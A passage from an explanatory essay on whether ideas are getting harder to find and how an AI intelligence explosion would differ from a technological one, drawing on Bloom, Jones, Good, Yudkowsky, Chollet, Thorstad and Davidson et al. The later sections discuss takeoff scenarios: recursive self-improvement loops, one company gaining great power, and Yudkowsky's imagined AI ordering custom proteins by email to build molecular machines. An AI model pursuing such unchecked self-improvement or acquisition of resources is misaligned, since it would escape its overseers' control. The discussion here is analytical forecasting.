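| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23 times as much | Productivity growth fell by nearly half |

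Chip makers needed 18 times the research effort to keep up the same growth, so their research productivity fell by a factor of 18. For the whole economy, it fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

Even so, chips would have improved far more slowly without the extra researchers. At the research productivity of 2014, a research effort the size of 1971's would have increased the number of transistors on a chip by only about 2% a year (35% divided by 18). The number would have taken about 36 years to double instead of two. This assumes that researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1 in Charles Jones's growth equation). If they duplicate enough that λ is ½, the smaller group would have managed about 8% a year.

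One explanation for falling research productivity is that people find the easy ideas first. Another, which the economist Benjamin Jones proposed in 2009, is that researchers have to learn more before they can contribute anything new. He found that as knowledge grows, inventors are older when they make their first invention and work in larger teams.

### What counts as an idea?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that these results depend on how an idea is defined. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea increases the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chip makers were adding over a million times as many transistors per year by 2014. For medicine, Bloom and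 colleagues did count fixed amounts (years of life saved), which Guzey and colleagues call inconsistent.

In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and his co-authors say that ideas have no natural unit, so they ask how much research it takes to sustain percentage growth, the kind that has raised living standards. If a rising number of researchers produces only fixed yearly gains, sustaining percentage growth must be harder still. This is a good defence of their conclusion about growth, but it doesn't establish that researchers have fewer ideas. They concede in the paper that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title.

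The figure for the whole economy has a different problem. It relies on total factor productivity, the part of output not accounted for by the amount of labour and capital. In the United States this measure fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Italian technology didn't get worse over that half-century, so the measure must also reflect recessions, badly allocated resources and other influences. This is a serious objection to using it for one decade or one struggling country, but a weaker objection to using it for a comparison over seventy years in a leading economy.

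The estimate for chips also depends on which research it includes. Counting only semiconductor research lowers the increase in effort from a factor of 18 to 8. Guzey and colleagues show that a few more assumptions could remove the increase altogether, but they find it implausible that the number of researchers needed to double chip density stayed constant.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, treat finding ideas and turning them into growth as separate steps. They matched patents to Census records of all US firms with employees. Like Bloom and colleagues, they found that spending on research and development (R&D) had risen roughly threefold since 1977 while growth in sales per worker had stayed fairly flat. But patents per dollar of R&D went up, and so did two measures of patent quality. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D spending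 by 10% later got about 2.6% more patents; by the 2010s, the increase was about 4.8%. Patents also predicted a firm's growth as well as they had before. Growth slowed because of other factors, which the study doesn't identify.

Even the later figure implies diminishing returns to research within a firm, because doubling R&D spending would bring only about 39% more patents. Fort and colleagues say their estimates are not causal and acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas. The ideas that matter most for growth may go unpatented.

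Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, suggest a way to reconcile the two sides. They found that the returns to R&D in US manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, and that new technologies were making rivals' technologies obsolete faster. If both findings are right, each firm could get more from its research while the economy as a whole gained less. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five ways of measuring research productivity and reports that they do not rise and fall together, so no single measure is likely to settle the dispute.

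### Soviet mathematicians

It is hard to tell from long-run trends whether adding researchers speeds up a field or a promising field attracts researchers. Economists have therefore looked for events that suddenly sent researchers into some fields and not others.

Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied one such event. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades. In 1936 the authorities attacked the mathematician Nikolai Luzin, partly for saving his best results for foreign journals, and his colleagues began publishing almost exclusively in Russian. Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialize in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American paper on statistics.

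When the Soviet Union collapsed, over 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to a 2012 NBER research summary. Americans who worked on integral equations suddenly gained many new colleagues and competitors, while American statisticians gained few.

Borjas and Doran found that after Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States, the Americans whose work most overlapped with theirs became less productive, although Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had called the contact with Soviet visitors "fantastic" in 1990. These Americans were less likely to write a very influential paper and more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the loss, so American mathematics had more talented people but not much more output.

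Diaconis may still have been right about the ideas. University posts and journal space were limited, so the newcomers partly displaced people who were already there. The émigrés' students published more than other students at the same institutions, but the losses among students of Americans in the affected fields were larger. Counts of papers and citations can't fully show whether the new theorems were worth more than the ones they displaced.

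### German Jewish chemists

Chemistry in the 1930s gives a more encouraging result. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, traced 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities. By 1941, 93 of them had lost their posts, 26 of whom went on to work in the United States.

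The US patent office sorts inventions into classes by technology. The study compared 60 classes in which the émigrés held patents with 106 in which only other German chemists held patents. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. To check this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they couldn't have been planning for careers in America. The estimate rose to 71%. They think the earlier estimate was too low because antisemitism kept émigrés out of some of the most promising areas. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. However, their estimates shrink noticeably when they allow for existing trends in each class, so the true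 effect may be smaller.

Neither study found that established researchers became more productive, although the two results look contradictory. The gain in chemistry came from newcomers to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. Chemical firms could hire more inventors if it was profitable, while the number of mathematics professorships changed slowly. This difference suggests that an influx of researchers speeds up a field mainly when there are jobs for the people the influx attracts.

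### The break in scientific exchange after 1914

Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) studied what happens when researchers can no longer easily learn from one another. During the First World War, scientists in the Allied countries and the Central Powers lost access to much of each other's work. The Allies then boycotted German and Austrian scientists until well into the 1920s.

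The war disrupted almost everyone's research, so the study compared scientists in fields that had relied on the best recent work from abroad with those in fields that had relied on work from their own country. After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

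The losses were twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Scientists did worse when they lost contact with others, which supports the idea of a collective brain. The difference in losses also suggests that a small amount of excellent work matters more than the number of people publishing.

### Can a field become too large?

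Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that in larger fields, a greater share of citations goes to papers that are already well known. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received about 9% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and about 17% when it published 100,000. The most-cited papers in large fields also tended to stay the same from year to year.

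Chu and Evans think that readers with too many new papers fall back on the ones everybody knows, so new ideas have trouble gaining attention. *Below the Surface* (2026) argues that the way scientific work is selected adds to the effect of volume. But citations measure attention more directly than progress. An old paper may remain among the most cited because it is correct and useful, as a standard method often is. Chu and Evans's study is good evidence that it is harder for new work to become central in a large field, and weaker evidence that the field makes less progress.

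A field's leading scientists may also keep newcomers away. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leaders had lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. Within about five years, the newcomers had made up for the collaborators' decline. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to be highly cited.

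The total amount of research therefore changed little, but its direction changed and some of it was more influential. Azoulay and colleagues found that few of the scientists had controlled grants or journals. They think outsiders were mostly reluctant to challenge a leader who was still working. The study can't show how much fields gained from these scientists while they were alive, so it doesn't establish that leading scientists hold science back overall. Waldinger, who studied German universities, found that doctoral students suffered when the Nazis drove out their eminent supervisors, though the colleagues who remained did not become less productive.

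### Small teams and large ones

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) studied over 65 million papers, patents and software projects and found that small teams tend to disrupt a field while large teams tend to develop existing ideas. They measured disruption by how later authors cite a paper:

D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its sources. If a is 30, b is 10 and c is 60, the score is 0.2. A paper scores close to 1 if later papers cite it and almost never cite its sources, and close to −1 if they nearly always cite both.

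Later research has mostly found the same pattern. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) cites Coles's 2024 study of 29 million papers, which found that very large collaborations tended to build on existing lines of thought. Average disruptiveness scores have also fallen over time. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists studies of this decline, including Funk and Owen-Smith's 2017 finding that US patents had become less disruptive since the late 1970s.

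The formula can score newer papers too low because, as Alexander Petersen and colleagues point out, authors now cite many more works than they used to. A paper with a long list of sources is more likely to share one with the papers that cite it, which lowers its score even if the paper is just as original.

Team size also depends on the problem. It took more than a thousand scientists to detect gravitational waves in 2015, almost a century after Albert Einstein predicted them on his own. Their work developed an existing idea, but no small team could have done it. If Benjamin Jones is right that researchers now have to specialize more, some large teams exist because nobody knows enough to do the work alone, and breaking them up would not make them more original.

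### Would somebody else have found it?

Several of these studies suggest that a few outstanding people matter a great deal, but different people often make the same discovery at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples, including calculus, natural selection and logarithms, which Napier and Joost Bürgi developed independently. They argued that the share of able people hardly changes from one generation to the next, while the available tools and knowledge do change. Newton and Leibniz, for example, could both build on Descartes's equations, which nobody born a century earlier could have done.

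The sociologist Robert Merton agreed that most discoveries would have happened anyway, but he still saw a role for genius. He found that the nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently, but it took many people to make them all. On this view, an exceptional scientist does the work of many others, even though no single discovery depends on that scientist.

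The psychologist Dean Simonton offered a simpler explanation based on chance. Suppose many people work on a problem and each has a small probability of solving it. If μ people solve a problem on average, the probability that exactly n people solve it is μⁿe^(−μ)/n!. With μ at 0.7, this formula fits Simonton's list of 579 multiple discoveries well:

| Independent discoverers | Cases in Simonton's list | Cases the formula predicts for every 449 pairs |
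|---|---|---|
| 2 | 449 | 449 |
| 3 | 104 | 105 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 |

(The remaining case had eight discoverers.)

In this model, about half of the problems go unsolved, 35% have one solver, and the rest have two or more. Hundreds of multiple discoveries can therefore occur even though no particular discovery is inevitable. If twice as many people work on the same problems, μ rises to 1.4 and the share solved rises from 50% to 75%. The number of problems solved grows by only half because people duplicate each other's work more often. The model assumes that all problems are equally hard, which is certainly false, and other models might fit equally well.

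Researchers have recently found more systematic ways to identify multiple discoveries. Michaël Bikard (2020) used software to look for pairs of papers that later authors consistently cite together for the same finding. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025) identified teams that had been working on the same protein structure by using a public database where biologists record their results before publishing them. Most of the teams that lost such a race still published, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations than the winners'. In these cases the discovery would clearly have come soon without the winning team. But working out a known protein's structure is a well-defined task, so these races may be weak evidence about discoveries that begin with a new question.

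Most plausibly, existing tools and knowledge determine when a discovery becomes possible, while the number and ability of the people working on it affect how soon somebody makes it.

### What the lists leave out

A list of multiple discoveries can't show what share of all discoveries were multiple, because it leaves out those that only one person made. For most of these, nobody knows whether someone else would have made the same discovery a year later, a century later or never. The list also omits researchers who gave up when they heard that a rival had succeeded, so multiple discoveries look rarer than they might have been if those researchers had continued.

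The lists can also overstate how often people make the same discovery, because compilers have to decide when two discoveries are the same. Thomas Kuhn (1959) examined the conservation of energy, one of the standard examples, and named twelve people who had grasped important parts of it within a few decades. He found that hardly any two of them had said the same thing. Their discoveries look the same only because later physicists knew how the parts fitted together.

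Some entries also group discoveries made many years apart. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other scientists largely ignored them until 1900, when three botanists reported similar results. This partly supports Ogburn and Thomas's view, because the three botanists reached the result once biologists knew much more about cells. But Mendel had reached it without that knowledge, and his discovery had little effect on biology until others were ready to use it.

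## How does an intelligence explosion differ from a technological explosion?

The two differ mainly in who does the research. In an intelligence explosion, machines do it, so each improvement in the machines also adds to the effort that goes into the next one. In a technological explosion, people do it with steadily better tools, and the gains build up across a whole economy.

### Good's argument

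The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the classic case for an intelligence explosion in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
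3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

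If somebody can build such a machine at all, the first three steps are hard to fault, but the fourth is weaker. If the best machine people can build is better at design than they are, it can design a machine better than itself. If the new machine is also a better designer, it can do the same. But the argument doesn't establish how large these improvements are or how long each one takes. If the improvements shrink quickly, like those of the compiler that rewrites itself, the machines could keep improving forever without becoming much better.

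In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already described how this might happen. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine like a human baby would cost many times as much, but one like a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He used "explosive" development to mean progress far faster than any science had ever made.

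Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In 1965 he still thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's page of quotations from him. He underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but that error isn't evidence about what would happen after someone built it.

Good also considered whether machine intelligence might have a limit. A brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organize, like a business that has grown too large. He thought it more likely that human intelligence is limited by the body, for example by the size of head a person can carry without becoming top-heavy, which would not constrain a machine.

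### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the gap in Good's fourth step into his main question. He asks how large the returns are when a system uses its thinking to improve its thinking, by getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. As in his compiler example, k is the number of further improvements each improvement leads to.

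The speed of the process also depends on how long each cycle takes. Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made critical nuclear reaction in Chicago in December 1942, with a k of 1.0006. The reaction could sustain itself only with the 0.6% of neutrons that came out late, so it doubled every two minutes. If all the neutrons had come out immediately and k had been the same, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that improves by rewriting its own code could progress much faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory, even if both have the same k.

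Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes:

- If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems take exponentially more computing power for each equal step of improvement. Suppose 1,000 units of work bring a return equal to the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.908. Reinvesting that return raises it only to 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing.
- If k is slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up, but no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress.
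- If k is well above 1 and the cycles are short, there is an intelligence explosion. The first system to get sustained returns rewrites its software, obtains more hardware and quickly leaves everyone else behind.

Intelligence combustion, which Yudkowsky roughly attributes to Robin Hanson, is close to a technological explosion. Hanson has modelled an economy that runs copies of human minds on computers and doubles within months. The copies don't have to be smarter than people, so Yudkowsky does not count this as an intelligence explosion.

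Yudkowsky expects the third outcome mainly because people developed farming, science and computers with essentially the same brains. They could use these advances to make better tools, but not to get larger brains, faster neurons or better basic methods of thinking. An AI could invest in all three. This is a good reason to think that AI has a way of improving that civilization has lacked, but not that the returns would be high.

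### Civilization as the system that improves itself

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, drew a different lesson from the same history in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that a gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have known very little. In passages quoted in Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Chollet argues that human problem-solving ability lies mostly outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other shared tools.

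On this view, civilization is the system that improves itself, and it has been doing so for a long time. No person could build a superhuman AI alone, and Chollet expected that no single AI could build a better one alone either. Smarter machines would help improve their successors, as earlier tools did, without changing the nature of the process. He thought progress would stay roughly linear, because whenever one part of a system improves quickly, other parts become bottlenecks.

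In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things like technological artifacts. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved greatly. Techne also varies more from person to person. They conclude that if machines overtake people in techne, the transition will probably be prolonged rather than explosive, so human organizations could keep control of AI.

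The reasoning is presumably that a machine has further to go from matching the least capable person to matching the most capable. But distance alone doesn't determine how long this takes. A person needs years to learn to use a laboratory or an engineering program, while a machine that learned once could immediately pass the skill to its copies.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that machines designing machines would be less of a change than it seems, because people already use the latest machines to build the next ones. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 called Intel a self-improving superintelligence made of people and computers. Faster chips let Intel run better simulations and leave more of the design work to software, which helped it make faster chips. Yet both Intel's and Google's growth had slowed as the companies became larger.

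Naam's example of Intel shows that a feedback loop doesn't always cause runaway growth, but revenue and staff numbers are poor measures of how well the loop worked. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling regularly even as the company's growth slowed. Intel's engineers also couldn't make themselves think faster, which is the limitation Yudkowsky expects AI to remove.

Vinding adds that even a million times as many programmers would soon run short of hardware and energy. He thinks asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. He accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but he thinks recent trends give some reason to doubt that it will do so again.

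### Where the two accounts agree and conflict

| | Intelligence explosion | Technological explosion |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | Machines' general ability to solve problems, including how to design machines | The whole stock of tools, methods and knowledge |
| Who does the improving | Mostly machines, perhaps a single system or company | Everyone who makes, uses or adapts tools |
| How the gain spreads | People or machines copy the software, unless the leader keeps it secret | Trade, teaching, imitation and migration |
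| What slows it | Harder improvements, limited computing power and the time it takes to train new systems | The slowest necessary part of the economy, such as energy or factories |

Either kind of explosion could cause the other. Good expected his machines to make giant strides in medicine every month. Chollet expected civilization to create superhuman AI eventually, so a technological explosion could produce the machines that an intelligence explosion requires.

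An intelligence explosion would also soon need physical technology. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that learns to predict protein structures, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular machines and eventually faster computers. The program AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of natural protein structures in 2020, but the later steps are still speculative.

The two accounts differ on how much an advanced AI would depend on everyone else. Chollet and Vinding expect it to rely on the rest of the economy for most of what it uses. Yudkowsky thinks a single system could soon supply nearly everything it needs to keep improving. The number of machines matters less because, as Good pointed out, whether machines that communicate closely enough count as one is a matter of definition.

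### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Chollet argued that if the brain were what limits problem solving, people with very high IQs would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human beings are too alike for this to be a good test. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's. He couldn't have had an entirely new mental ability either, because complex abilities depend on many genes working together. If an ability needs ten genes and half the population has each one, only about one person in 1,000 has all ten. Natural selection can't easily build an ability that comes together so rarely.

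He also argued that a single system can sometimes outdo what civilization has achieved. AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go from scratch by playing against itself. Within three days it was far better than any human player, even though people had been accumulating knowledge of the game for centuries.

AlphaGo Zero is a clear counterexample to the claim that a single system can never surpass civilization's accumulated knowledge. It is weaker evidence about research, because AlphaGo Zero didn't design its successor and Go gives faster feedback than research does. A Go program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, whereas an AI researcher may need weeks of computing to find out whether an idea works.

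Chollet also argued that general intelligence doesn't exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world has patterns, so some methods are more general than others in practice. He gave the example of predicting coin tosses. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance is right about only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, can learn the bias of any coin. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a chance of about 67%. A person can also notice a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule can't detect. Yudkowsky is right that the theorem sets no useful limit on how intelligent a machine can be.

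The two also disagreed about the speed of past progress. Chollet said that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science, and blamed bureaucracy for its pace, but he pointed out that world economic output has grown exponentially. They can both be right, because scientific progress and economic output can grow at different rates.

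### Why don't chimpanzees have our tools?

In his reply, Yudkowsky repeatedly asked why, if human ability comes mostly from shared tools, humans developed those tools and chimpanzees did not. Chimpanzees are also part of a larger environment, but the limits of the smartest chimpanzee don't show that no animal could ever reach the Moon. Anyone who argues that minds can't greatly outdo their surroundings therefore has to explain why human minds did.

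Vinding answers that the human brain was only one of several advantages. People also walk upright, have vocal cords suited to speech and hands capable of fine movement, and can acquire culture. He doesn't think there is one scale of intelligence on which a species or a machine crosses a single threshold, and he points out that chimpanzees do better than people on some mental tasks.

Vinding's list probably gives too little weight to the brain. Deaf people who sign participate fully in human culture without using their voices, and chimpanzees raised by people don't learn algebra. Some difference between human and chimpanzee brains must explain why only humans began to accumulate so much culture. But people had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, so that difference alone can't explain when farming or spaceflight appeared.

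Both accounts could be true. A change in the brain could have let humans learn reliably from others, and shared tools could account for most of the progress since. If so, the human example shows that crossing a threshold in ability can have enormous effects, but it is little evidence that machines will reach another such threshold.

### The difference in one equation

In Charles Jones's growth equation, dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ, λ allows for duplicated research and φ for the effect of existing ideas on finding new ones. Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The research effort L is then proportional to A, so

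dA/dt = c·A^(λ+φ)

where c is a constant. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of c·A^(λ+φ−1). If λ + φ is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is more than 1, growth accelerates, and if it is less than 1, growth slows. Each doubling takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the one before.

The table compares two cases. In both, λ is ½ and the first doubling takes a year, but φ is ¾ in one and ¼ in the other:

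| | Months when λ + φ = 1.25 | Months when λ + φ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 10.1 | 14.3 |
| Third doubling | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| Fifth doubling | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| Tenth doubling | 2.5 | 57.1 |
| All ten doublings | 62 | 295 |

Ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, take about five years in the first case and nearly 25 in the second. In the first case, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 6.25 years, so something must stop the acceleration before then.

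In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) express the same condition in a form that is easier to measure: progress accelerates if doubling the input to research more than doubles the output. In Jones's model, each doubling of a steadily growing research effort leads to λ/(1 − φ) doublings of A. This ratio is 2 in the first case and ⅔ in the second. When φ is below 1, the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ exceeds 1. For AI software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both cases in the table.

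When people do the research, the number of researchers (L) doesn't rise just because technology (A) improves. If that number stays constant, growth accelerates only if φ alone is greater than 1, which means that existing ideas make new ones much easier to find. Otherwise, a technological explosion needs ever more researchers. In Michael Kremer's model of early history, population growth provided them until people with higher incomes began to have fewer children. AI could provide them again, since people can run more AI researchers whenever the software improves.

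### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) rejects the idea that machine intelligence will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters haven't provided enough evidence for it, though he doesn't call it physically impossible.

He criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom supposed that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant research effort, in line with past progress in computing. If the system then does its own research, growth keeps accelerating. Yudkowsky gives a similar calculation, in which computer speeds double after 18 months, then after another 9, then another 4.5, and become infinite after 36 months in total. Yudkowsky doesn't trust the figures,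 but he thinks researchers who could speed up their own thinking would make faster progress than before.

Thorstad objects that research effort on chips was not constant, citing Bloom and colleagues' finding that it rose 18-fold. He also cites medicine, where American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s.

This refutes the assumption that research effort stays constant, but it doesn't rule out acceleration. While research effort on chips doubled about four times, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That is about five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, well above the threshold of one. Davidson and colleagues reach a similar figure for computing power per dollar. So growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, provided research effort grows along with the technology.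 However, the figure of five reflects equipment as well as researchers' work, and AI would directly increase only the researchers' work.

Thorstad also doubts that machine intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be strange to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

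Whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 to about a hundred to one. A steady rise in a program's rating is therefore an exponential rise in its odds against a fixed opponent. Some of the rise comes from better software. According to Yudkowsky, the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than the earlier computer Deep Blue, with about a fifth of the computing power.

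Still, Thorstad's doubt affects whether the equation predicts acceleration. If L is proportional to the square root of A, doubling A increases useful research effort by only about 41%, and growth accelerates only if λ/2 + φ > 1. In the table's accelerating case, λ/2 + φ is exactly 1, so growth would be steady instead.

Thorstad also objects that bottlenecks limit acceleration. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He guesses that making AI researchers think 1,000 times as fast might speed up progress only 50-fold, because they would still have to wait for experiments. But he expects intelligent systems to find ways around bottlenecks, as the world economy has often done. Thorstad's point is correct for any fixed bottleneck, so progress can keep accelerating only if the slow parts improve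 too.

Thorstad is most persuasive about how long high returns would last. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that small increases in design ability can lead to large improvements in what people design, citing Turing and the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Similarly, even if the estimate of 1.2 for AI software is correct now, the returns could fall below 1 long before machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

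### Three feedback loops

Software is only one of the things that AI could improve. Davidson and his co-authors, who wrote their paper for the research organization Forethought, describe three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms and training data, which lead to better AI.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which can run more capable AI or more copies of it.
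- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, including mining the raw materials, and so produce more chips.

They estimate how strong each loop would be on its own. Room for growth here means how much "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software, could increase before reaching physical limits:

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating progress | Room for growth |
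|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new leading model | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5 times, using energy captured on Earth |

They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the first two loops together and about 90% for all three. They call these numbers very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The limits to growth are also uncertain. For software, they estimate that training the first human-level AI would take about 10^5 times as much computation as a person needs to learn, and they guess that a further 10^7-fold improvement might be possible beyond the human brain. These estimates partly answer Thorstad's point about physical constraints, since limits that distant would leave room for a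 lot of growth.

The chip production loop is the slowest, but Davidson and colleagues think it is the most likely to accelerate. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and more than doubles it if the robots also improve robot technology even slightly. Scarce raw materials could reduce this output, though in the past new methods have more than made up for shortages.

The delays matter most for software. In the accelerating case above, the ninth doubling takes three months, about as long as it takes to train one new model. For progress to continue at that pace, either training must become quicker or each new model must bring more than one doubling. Davidson and colleagues therefore think machines are very unlikely to go from human-level intelligence to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, which is how Bostrom defined a fast takeoff.

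The software loop alone fits the usual picture of an intelligence explosion. It could happen inside one company, most likely in the United States, and give that company a great deal of power. Adding the chip technology loop would involve firms in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An explosion with all three loops would also depend on mines, power stations and builders around the world, and countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would have an advantage.

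An explosion that uses all three loops therefore has much in common with a technological explosion. AI and robots work to remove the hardware shortage that Vinding expects to slow AI down. The gains come from many industries and countries, and physical technology improves along with software. The main difference is that machines supply the research and labour, so growth doesn't depend on the number of people.

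Davidson and colleagues consider several sequences plausible. In one, software quickly improves by a factor of about 1,000, then slows down until better chips and more factories become available. In their most gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough to accelerate progress, and the explosion begins only once robots build factories. AI would at first improve at about the same pace as in 2020–2024, so people might not be able to distinguish the early years from ordinary technological progress.

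## Are AI systems tools for inventors or inventors themselves?

In 2026, AI systems did a large share of the day-to-day work of AI research, but people still chose most of the problems and judged the results. By most reasonable standards this makes the systems tools, though they now do many things that only researchers used to do.

### A test with four questions

Four questions help to distinguish a tool from an inventor:

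1. Who chooses the problem?
2. Who carries out the steps?
3. Who judges the result?
4. Does output keep rising when nobody adds more people?

Henry Briggs's logarithm tables spared astronomers many steps of calculation, but astronomers still did the rest of the work, and the tables gave only a one-time increase in their output. Arthur and Polak's program carried out every step of building circuits and also evaluated the results, but it could not add to the list of needs that Arthur and Polak had written for the circuits to meet.

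Golius urged Descartes to try Pappus's problem, but nobody credits Golius with inventing coordinates. Descartes made the smaller choices that mattered, such as treating the product of two lengths as another length. The question of who chose the problem therefore has to include who chose which approach to try and when to give it up.

The fourth question matters most for whether growth can accelerate. *Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) compares AI to writing and describes its effect with two kinds of equation. The first treats AI as a tool. Output is the product of human ability, accessible knowledge and human effort, and AI multiplies the ability and the effort, so without human effort there is no output, however good the AI. The second allows for AI as an inventor. Output is a sum over tasks, each done by either a person or an AI, so it can keep growing with no people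 at all. The paper includes no measurements of its own, so choosing between the equations requires evidence from elsewhere.

### What Anthropic means by "leads"

Most of the evidence comes from the AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests can show what a model is able to do, but not how much it speeds up the development of the next one.

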